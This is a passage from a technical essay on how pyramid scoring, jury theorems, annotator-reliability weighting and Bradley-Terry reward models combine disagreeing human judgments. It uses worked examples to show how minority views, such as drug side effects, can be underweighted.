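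The instructions also affect how well models make disagreement explicit. The LLaMA and Qwen models scored only 1.95 to 2.78 on this when they first answered questions about the reviews and then summarized their answers. The two Qwen models scored above 6 when they merged the reviews directly.

Researchers suggest several reasons why models favor majority views even when they aren't rewarded for it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that minority views are often scarce in training text. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) points to the mix of opinions in the input. Unless someone controls that mix, models tend to tilt it further toward the majority. Either problem would add to the effect of a pyramid reward. As with rare words in image captions, training can't reinforce minority content that the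 model seldom writes.

None of these studies involved training a model on pyramid weights. They establish that minority content is vulnerable, and Hafid and colleagues' results show that the voting rule itself does badly on real opinions. We can so far only predict from the arithmetic how much more minority content a model would drop after training on a pyramid score.

### Do pooled weights represent each assessor?

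The best evidence on the other side comes from Lin and Demner-Fushman, who found that pooling votes brought the results closer to individual opinions. They ranked all the question-answering systems submitted to TREC by each assessor's labels alone, by the official assessor's labels, and by the weights from all ten assessors together. The table shows how well the official and pooled rankings agreed with the individual ones, on average, using Kendall's tau:

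| Year | Official assessor compared with the other nine | Ten-assessor pyramid compared with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| 2004 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
| 2005 | 0.884 | 0.927 |

The improvement was statistically significant in all three years. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, covering nine additional assessors over three years, the pooled ranking was closer to the assessor's own ranking than the official ranking was. The one exception was a small drop, from 0.908 to 0.899. These results are a good reason to use ten people's labels rather than one person's when choosing between them.

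Part of the agreement is built in, because each assessor's own votes make up a tenth of the pyramid and all ten assessors voted on the same list of nuggets. These problems are fairly minor, and the main limitation is that the correlations compare rankings of systems, averaged over 50 to 75 questions. People can agree about which system is best while disagreeing about what an answer should contain.

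Suppose three systems answer the drug-trial question with four facts each, and some of those facts are irrelevant. A fourth system has been trained on the pyramid score:

| System | Facts in its answer | Pyramid score | Shared with a cost writer | Shared with a side-effect writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S, C1, H1, one irrelevant | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |
| B | S, three irrelevant | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Four irrelevant | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
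| Trained | S, C1, C2, C3 | 1.00 | 4 | 1 |

Both blocs rank the first three systems in the same order as the pyramid, so all the correlations are 1. The blocs disagree completely about what matters beyond the main result, but a better system finds more of what each of them wants. Their disagreement affects the ranking only when a system favors one bloc's facts, as the trained system does. It comes first in the pyramid ranking, but for the side-effect writers it is no better than system B. This problem would not show up among the systems submitted to TREC from 2003 to 2005 if none of them consistently favored one group's facts.

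Averaging over questions can also hide the problem, because someone in the minority on one question may be in the majority on the next. The losses then roughly cancel in a system's average, even though a reader who asked only the first question gets nothing to offset theirs.

Two rankings can correlate very highly and still disagree seriously about one system. TREC received 63 submissions in 2004. If two rankings of them were identical except that one system came first in one and last in the other, their tau would still be 0.94, about the average for that year. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2004, when the disagreements were probably small and scattered. But a developer who trains a model on a pyramid score cares about that model in particular.

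A more direct check would be to count how many facts from each reference appear in the trained model's answer. For the top-scoring text in the drug trial, the counts are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average of 2.8 is higher than for any other four-fact text, but it doesn't show that the text includes only the main result from four of the references.

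## When is a minority judgment legitimate and when is it a mistake?

Giving little weight to rare content does no harm if most of that content is error, but if most of it is insight or something that a different group of readers needs, the low weight trains a model to leave out valuable information.

Checking a summary against the source documents makes false claims easy to find, without counting how many references include them. In van Halteren and Teufel's summaries of the BBC's Fortuyn report, 237 of the 256 units appeared in fewer than half of the summaries. At most 87 of those 237 were missing from the report, so at least 150 (63%) were in it. Whether those units belonged in a summary is harder to judge, and checking the source can't settle it.

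### Condorcet's case for the majority

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published his *jury theorem* in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, and it has three premises:

- One of the answers is correct, whatever the group decides.
- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and p is greater than one half.
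- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under these premises, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority correct if p = 0.6 | Majority correct if p = 0.4 |
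|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column shows what happens when voters are worse than chance: adding more of them makes the group almost certain to be wrong.

Even when all the premises hold, a small minority can be right fairly often. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and each writer is right with probability p, a vote of a to b makes the majority's answer (p/(1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ times as likely as the minority's. For a vote of 4 to 1 with p = 0.6, this ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the lone dissenter is right 23% of the time. With p = 0.8, the dissenter is right only 1.5% of the time. The strength of the evidence from a weight of 1 out of 5 therefore depends heavily on how good the writers are.

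### Does importance have a right answer?

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, say the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that one option is objectively correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that some judgments, such as those of taste, may not have an objectively correct answer.

The question of what matters may have a right answer, but only once we name the reader and the purpose. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know that it can damage the liver, even if few writers mention it. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem in elections, where voters might be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The theorem can apply only after someone settles which question the voters are answering.

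One could instead define importance as the share of all potential writers who would include a fact. This is close to the "emergent consensus" that Nenkova and Passonneau describe. There is then a right answer, which a set of references estimates as a poll would. But this definition makes the majority right automatically, so the count is no longer evidence that the minority made a mistake.

Another possibility is that each writer judges what would be best for a reader like themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting can then find the option that is best for most people, under fairly idealized assumptions. But majority voting ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose six readers would each lose 1 point of benefit if a summary left out a cost fact, while four would each lose 5 if it left out a side effect. Leaving out the side effect would do more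 harm (20 points versus 6), but pyramid scoring would give the cost fact more weight.

Lin and Demner-Fushman reject the first premise, writing that people have "legitimate differences in opinion" about a nugget's importance and that no correct answer exists. They still propose to smooth out these differences by adding up votes. Smoothing makes sense for measurement errors, which scatter around a true value. If the differences are legitimate, the total describes the group but may not suit any of its members. Pooling did bring the system rankings closer to the individual assessors' own, but that doesn't make the outvoted assessors wrong.

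### Knowledge and shared mistakes

When a question has a right answer, pyramid scoring can work with a weaker second premise than Condorcet's. Under a tight length limit, the chance that a writer includes an important fact may be well below half. With enough references, the weights still rank facts correctly if writers include important facts more often than unimportant ones. For example, if writers include one fact 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, five references rank the two correctly in 79% of cases and reverse them in 6%.

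Pyramid scoring assumes that the more references mention a fact, the more it matters. This assumption fails when only a few writers know enough to see that a fact matters. Suppose one writer in ten knows and mentions that a drug interacts dangerously with a common painkiller, while half mention the size of the drug's manufacturer. The manufacturer's size will rank higher, and adding more references will only make that wrong ranking more certain.

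Adding less knowledgeable voters can also give a good judge's opinion too little weight. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two other people are right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. It would take about 40 of the weaker voters to match the expert.

Independence is hard to achieve even if the writers never speak to one another, because they have usually read the same articles, followed the same instructions and learned similar ideas about what a summary should contain. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that allows for such common causes. Suppose each writer has a 70% chance of being right on four prompts out of five, but a shared influence reduces it to 30% on the fifth. A single writer is then right 62% of the time and a majority of five 70%. Larger groups approach 80% but can't exceed it, because they become almost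 certain to be wrong on the misleading prompts.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec contrasts two explanations of disagreement. One is that people's answers differ because of random noise. The other is that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. If the second explanation is right, a good method should find the small group that knows more.

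*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The *surprisingly popular* answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect most people to get it wrong.

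To see why this works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these percentages and starts out thinking that the two cases are equally likely. Each person then updates on their own answer. For a yes voter, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so their prediction for the share of yes votes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. The same calculation for a no voter gives the last column:

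| | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of votes | 60% | 40% |
| Their probability that Philadelphia is the capital | 60% | 20% |
| Their predicted share of yes votes | 78% | 66% |

The average prediction is 73% yes and 27% no. The actual vote is 60% yes and 40% no, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is the correct answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions. For most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little chance to overturn the majority. The economist Aurelien Baillon raised this problem in an interview with MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, saying that if people have no idea what others think and predict 50–50, the surprisingly popular answer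 is just the majority's.

For some items, art professionals estimated the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price, so the vote counted the same shared knowledge repeatedly. Reference writers who share a convention about what belongs in a summary could make the same kind of mistake.

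The researchers could check the answers to all these items, so we can't tell from the results how well the rule would work for salience. One could ask each writer which facts they would include and how many others they think would include them. The rule might then select an important fact that mainly specialists know. It would be less useful for the side-effect writers in the drug trial. If everyone knows that 40% of writers have patients in mind, the predicted and actual shares for side effects are both 40%, so side effects are not surprisingly popular. If people predict 20%, side effects become surprisingly popular, but only because they underestimated how many others share the concern.

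### Weighting people by reliability

A different approach estimates how reliable each person is. The best-known method, by Dawid and Skene (1979), does this without an answer key. It starts with the majority's answers, measures how often each person agrees with them, and recomputes the answers with more weight for the people who agreed more. It repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

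Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give the formula for a yes-or-no vote. Applied to reference writers, s⁺ is the share of important facts that a writer includes, and s⁻ is the share of unimportant facts that the writer leaves out. Each time the writer includes a fact, the odds that the fact is important change by a factor of:

s⁺ ÷ (1 − s⁻)

If both shares are 0.9, the factor is 9. If both are 0.6, it is 1.5, so one writer with shares of 0.9 can outweigh five writers with shares of 0.6 who all disagree with that writer, but not six.

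This works well when people differ mainly in care or skill, but it can make things much worse when they differ in what they think matters. In the drug trial, the first majority count marks the main result and the three cost facts as important and the three side effects as unimportant. The side-effect writers included one of the four facts marked important and all three marked unimportant, so their s⁺ is 0.25, their s⁻ is 0, and their factor is 0.25. Each inclusion by one of these writers then counts as evidence against the fact, and when all four include it, the odds fall by a factor of 256.

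*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a partial remedy, a reliability score that combines a person's agreement with others and with their own earlier answers, in adjustable proportions. Someone who consistently holds an unusual view therefore keeps some influence. Another remedy is to test people on questions with known answers, but someone has to decide what the right answers about salience are.

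### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgments can help to identify slips. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as the sum of four parts:

label = true answer + effect of the item's difficulty + annotator's stable tendency + noise on that occasion

When the same person labels the same item twice, only the noise changes, so differences between the two labels show how much noise there is. In one illustration, an annotator first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the sun than Earth is, which is probably a slip. Another annotator twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. This annotator is consistent but lacks medical knowledge, so asking a third time wouldn't help.

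People who change their minds aren't always being careless, either. For *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labeled the passages of ancient stories by function several times. In two of the texts, the labels rarely began at the same place in different rounds, but they began one passage earlier or later about twice as often as expected by chance. The person seems to have assigned much the same functions in each round, but shifted by one passage.

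Chew and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether the annotations for a task look as if all annotators share one truth or as if each has their own. Running this test before training could indicate whether it makes sense to combine the references into one set of weights.

### Asking for reasons

Written reasons provide more information than a label alone. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names and marked which reasons made sense. A label counts as an error if the people who chose it no longer accept any of the reasons they gave for it.

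One pair consists of a statement that the price of certain newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction but later withdrew the label, because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three annotators still found the reason for the withdrawn label convincing.

By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Without them, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so much of the disagreement was real.

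Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether rare judgments tend to be mistakes. They ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors, nearly three times the rate for labels drawn at random. Rarity is therefore useful evidence of error. But the annotators stood by the other 58 labels, nearly all of which came from pairs with more than one valid label. Deleting the 100 rarest labels would have discarded more legitimate judgments than mistakes.

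These pairs came from a collection chosen for its disagreement, and deciding what follows from a sentence differs from deciding what belongs in a summary. The method also misses mistakes that their authors continue to defend. Still, one could easily ask reference writers why they included a fact, since "Patients need to know this" calls for a different response than "I thought the article said so."

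People's reasons can also reveal disagreement that counting their labels would miss. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, people chose the same label even though they understood the text differently.

### Looking for groups

Rare choices should be scattered across writers if they are slips, but made by the same writers if they reflect a shared view. In the drug trial, the same four of the ten writers include all three side effects, and the other six include none. There are 210 ways to choose four writers out of ten, so if the choices were unrelated, the chance that all three side effects would have the same four supporters would be 1 in 210², or 1 in 44,100.

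A pattern like this practically rules out independent mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the group is right, because its members may have learned the same false belief. A lone expert has no group and would look like noise on a single prompt.

It can also be hard to know which groups to look for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses research in which race helped to predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content online were also very informative. If a developer finds no differences by age or gender, the disagreement may still have a systematic cause that nobody recorded.

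### What a unanimity filter removes

Keeping only the content that everyone agrees on may seem like a safe way to avoid errors. Chen and colleagues show why it isn't. They examine a rule from an earlier benchmark of financial reports, which keeps a rubric criterion only if all the judges agree, for every response, on whether the response meets it. If K judges grade M responses and each judgment has an independent chance e of being wrong, the criterion survives with probability:

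[(1 − e)ᴷ + eᴷ]ᴹ

The two terms are the chances that all the judges are right and that all of them are wrong. Three judges who each err 10% of the time agree on a given response with probability 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73. The criterion survives ten responses with probability 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

The formula does not depend on whether the criterion is informative. Criteria that are easy to judge are more likely to survive the filter, since an error rate of 2% would raise the survival rate to 55%. The filter is therefore more likely to remove a subtle but important criterion than an obvious and trivial one.

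The benchmark kept 25.5% of its criteria with three judges and ten systems, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, it would keep only 6.5% with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40, even though the criteria would be no worse. The actual decline is probably slower because some criteria are easier to judge than others.

Chen and colleagues replace this rule with a score of (1 + a)/(2 + M), where M is the number of responses and a is the number on which all the judges agree. A criterion with agreement on nine of ten responses scores 10/12, or 0.83, and passes a threshold of 0.8. On a set of legal tasks, filtering at this threshold raised Cohen's kappa with human graders from 0.60 to 0.74. But agreement among judges shows only that they can apply a criterion consistently, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts might still not endorse it. The judges can also share a bias.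 On the legal tasks, the judge models gave positive labels 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the humans.

### Disagreement as data

Some researchers argue against reducing disagreement to one answer. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term *human label variation* for differences that arise because people genuinely disagree, the task is subjective, or several answers are plausible, and argued that these differences carry information developers shouldn't discard. According to *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), a weak version of this approach preserves each annotator's labels, while a strong version also uses the disagreement in training and evaluation.

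Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that preserving variation is valuable in itself because it reflects the diversity of human values (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They cite Zhang and others, who analyzed two datasets used to train language models on human preferences and found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely annotation errors.

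Disagreement that persists as researchers collect more labels is, by itself, weak evidence that a minority judgment is legitimate, although supporters often point to it, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes in its review of the field. If 5% of people click the wrong button, the wrong answer will still have about 5% of the votes after a thousand people have answered. The size and pattern of the minority are more informative. For one sentence pair in the *VariErr* data, 100 earlier annotators had split 72 to 25 to 3. It would be hard to explain 25 votes as accidents, but the label with 3 votes was an error by the *VariErr* standard.

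Critics worry that calling variation legitimate can excuse bad data, though they don't generally deny that legitimate variation exists. Weber-Genzel and colleagues warn that variation often conceals errors, and *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about misread texts. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) declines to classify variation as signal or noise in advance. This caution seems right. Xu and colleagues define human label variation as *legitimate* disagreement, so one has to identify the errors before knowing what to preserve, and they concede that identifying them remains difficult in practice.

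Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, add that it makes quality control harder. Developers commonly use low agreement to detect spam and careless work, and they need a substitute if disagreement is welcome. They could include a few control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. For summaries, a control could be a trial report with one unmistakable main result. A writer who leaves out that result probably wasn't paying attention, but one who includes it passes even if they then choose side effects over costs.

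## How do pairwise preferences combine the same disagreements?

Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences instead of references. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with such a reward model. The reward model must give each answer a single number even when annotators disagree, so fitting it amounts to holding a vote, although nobody counts how many people would include a fact.

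### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formulated it again in 1952. Each item i has a strength pᵢ greater than zero, and the chance that it wins a comparison with item j is:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, one gets rewards from strengths by setting pᵢ equal to e to the power rᵢ. The formula becomes:

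P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for a difference of 1, and 95% for a difference of 3.

To fit the rewards, an algorithm looks for the values that minimize a loss:

loss = Σ −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), summed over all comparisons

A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the actual winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

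Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If there are no other answers, the best fit puts A ahead by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, which predicts exactly 60%. With more answers, one set of rewards usually can't match all the percentages. But at the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, so for every item i:

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times annotators compared i with j, and sᵢⱼ is the share of those comparisons that i won. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i, and the right side is the number it actually won. The model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as its errors cancel out for each item. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to Zermelo.

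### From wins to the Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. An option's total score is therefore the number of comparisons it would win if every voter compared every pair.

Now suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often, and let Wᵢ be the sum of item i's winning shares against all other items. The condition above says that Wᵢ equals the sum of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other items. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if the item also played against itself, gives:

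Wᵢ + ½ = f(rᵢ), where f(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − rⱼ), with j running over all items

The function f is the same for every item, and it always increases with t. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, so the fitted order is the Borda order.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pairwise preferences ranks answers by Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any answer any reward. Real reward models have limited data and must score answers that nobody compared, so they follow the Borda order only approximately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that developers end up using this voting rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

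Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the favorite of a majority, but red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these rankings gives the following predictions:

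| Preference | Share of people who hold it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most people prefer red to blue, although most prefer blue. It overestimates red's share against blue by 18 points and underestimates red's share against green by the same amount, so red's total is correct.

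Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this outcome counterintuitive. It is defensible because red is nobody's last choice, while two people rank blue last. The influence of green is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. Adding green gives red five more wins and blue only three, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Even with green included, red stays ahead only if people compare green with each of the other colors more than half as often as they compare red with blue.

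Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green could be a clumsy paraphrase of red. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce the same answer in many slightly different forms, and that the number of forms in the data depends largely on how developers sample and filter them. Near-duplicates can therefore change the rewards even if people's preferences stay the same. A pyramid avoids this problem because scoring an additional text doesn't change the score of any other text.

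The Borda count can also give annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of the three people who prefer blue falsely claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue comes first with 6.

### Comparing summaries of the drug trial

Suppose the six cost writers and four side-effect writers from the drug-trial example now compare four summaries (S is the main result, each C a cost fact and each H a side effect). Each writer prefers whichever summary shares more facts with their own reference:

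| Text | Points from 6 cost writers | Points from 4 side-effect writers | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, C1, C2, C3 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0.31 |
| S, C1, C2, H1 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0.10 |
| S, C1, H1, H2 | 6 | 8 | 14 | −0.10 |
| S, H1, H2, H3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | −0.31 |

The order is the same as under pyramid scoring, which works like approval voting. It also stays the same if the writers compare all 20 texts that combine S with three of the other six facts, and each tie counts as half a point. A model that fully maximizes this reward therefore leaves out the side effects too.

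Comparisons can still reveal preferences that references miss. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognizing good behavior than at describing it. Suppose two of the cost writers hadn't thought of side effects, but now see the text with H1 and prefer it to the text with three cost facts. The text with H1 then wins by 18 points to 16. The pyramid would still score the other text higher, because the two writers' references haven't changed.

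### Comparing single facts

Annotators in RLHF normally compare whole answers, but the writers could also compare individual facts. Let X be a fact that none of them included, such as the number of hospitals in the trial. Every writer ranks S first and X fifth. Cost writers put C1, C2 and C3 between them, in that order, and H1, H2 and H3 after X. Side-effect writers do the reverse, with H1, H2 and H3 before X and C1, C2 and C3 after it. The scores are:

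| Fact | Points from 6 cost writers | Points from 4 side-effect writers | Borda score | Pyramid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 42 | 28 | 70 | 10 |
| C1 | 36 | 8 | 44 | 6 |
| H1 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 4 |
| C2 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 6 |
| X | 18 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| H2 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| C3 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| H3 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The top four facts now include a side effect, because rankings contain information that references leave out. In the pyramid, C1 and C3 have the same weight, although everyone considers C1 more important. The cost writers rank C3 last among the cost facts, and the side-effect writers rank H1 first among the side effects. Each cost writer ranks H1 two places below C3, while each side-effect writer ranks it six places above. Choosing H1 over C3 therefore loses 6 × 2 = 12 points from the cost writers and gains 4 × 6 = 24 from the side-effect writers.

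H1 stays in the top four as long as the side-effect writers make up more than a quarter of the group. If p is the share of cost writers, H1 gets 2p + 6(1 − p) points per person and C3 gets 4p, which are equal at p = 0.75. But in a pyramid, the side-effect writers get any of the remaining places only if they make up at least half of the group.

This protection depends on people agreeing about the order within each set of three facts. If they disagree so much that the three cost facts tie in average rank, and so do the three side effects, each cost fact scores 34, X scores 30 and each side effect scores 26. The top four are then S and the three cost facts, as in the pyramid.

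The rankings also put X above C3, by 30 points to 24, although nobody included X and six of the ten writers prefer C3. X does well because everyone ranks it in the middle, while four people rank C3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favor bland options over distinctive ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. The references contain information that the rankings lack. Someone who ranks X fifth may consider it useful or trivial, but if all ten writers leave it out of their summaries, they probably don't think it's worth the space.

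How developers prepare the data can also determine whether H1 survives. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the minority's judgments before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then ranks options by how many head-to-head votes each wins, which is called the Copeland rule. The cost writers win every vote on which the blocs disagree, so the group's ranking matches theirs, and H1 falls from third place to sixth.

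### When majorities or everyone should get their way

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first.

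The Borda count fails the majority requirement in both examples. The majority's ranking is blue, red, green in the color example and the cost writers' ranking in the drug trial. Whether this failure is a fault depends on how much influence a minority should have, since a rule that met the requirement would exclude H1 from the top four.

A violation of Pareto optimality is much harder to justify, and the Borda count itself never produces one. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to that option. So a wins at least as often as b against every other option, and it also beats b directly.

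However, Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model can violate Pareto optimality when its rewards must be *linear*, meaning weighted sums of an answer's features. This can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses, even if every annotator ranks all the answers and each pair counts equally. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the result still holds after correcting it.

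A version with four answers and two features illustrates the problem:

| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Suppose 60% of readers value clarity twice as much as detail, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 40% want less detail and don't care about clarity, so they rank the answers D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward. The best linear fit gives detail a weight of about 0.20 and clarity about 0.10, so D loses more for being less detailed than it gains for being clearer.

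*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the size of the weights to a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, because large differences in reward increase the loss whenever some annotators prefer the lower-scoring answer. Pairs of very different answers have the most influence on how the fit uses the budget. C and D are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

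More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They also show that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealized dataset, where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. Even then, the model can fail the majority requirement.

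These proofs show that violations can happen, but not that they are common or large. Unanimous preferences are also rare among large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the requirement more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Nasipuri and colleagues designed a method that penalizes violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset of preferences about deliberation, it produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit, so the ordinary fit does violate some of these preferences in practice.

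Pyramid scoring satisfies Pareto optimality if each person judges texts of the same length by how many facts the texts share with that person's reference. A text that shares more facts with every reference must have a higher total.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Majority preferences don't always form a ranking. In another example by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing here, because no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

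No set of rewards can fit these preferences either, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To predict that two-thirds of people prefer red to blue, the reward model must give red a reward that is log 2, or 0.69, higher than blue's. Blue must also be 0.69 ahead of green, which puts red 1.39 ahead of green. But the third majority requires green to be 0.69 ahead of red. The best fit gives all three colors the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, and more data wouldn't improve it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that chance variation in training would probably give one color a slightly higher reward, and the language model would then learn to favor that color for no good reason.

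Dong and colleagues find that detecting finer differences between answers improves a reward model only up to a point. A model that treats two different answers as identical can't predict which one people prefer, but a model that distinguishes more answers may also encounter more cycles in people's preferences. When they tested this on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

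### Differences the reward model can't see

The drug-trial comparisons don't record whether an annotator has costs or patients in mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. They imagine a college admissions chatbot for high school students. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model based on users' comparisons, it learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who need the grant may lose a great deal.

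Even with hidden context, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit under mild conditions if people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This assumption is reasonable for random errors, but it fails when an option is extremely valuable to some people and nearly worthless to others, as may be true of a warning about side effects.

When readers disagree, even unlimited comparisons may not show which option is better on average. Suppose half the readers prefer a summary with a warning and half prefer one without it. The warning might be worth +3 to those who want it and −1 to the others, for an average of +1. Or it might be worth +1 and −3, for an average of −1. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish them from the comparisons alone.

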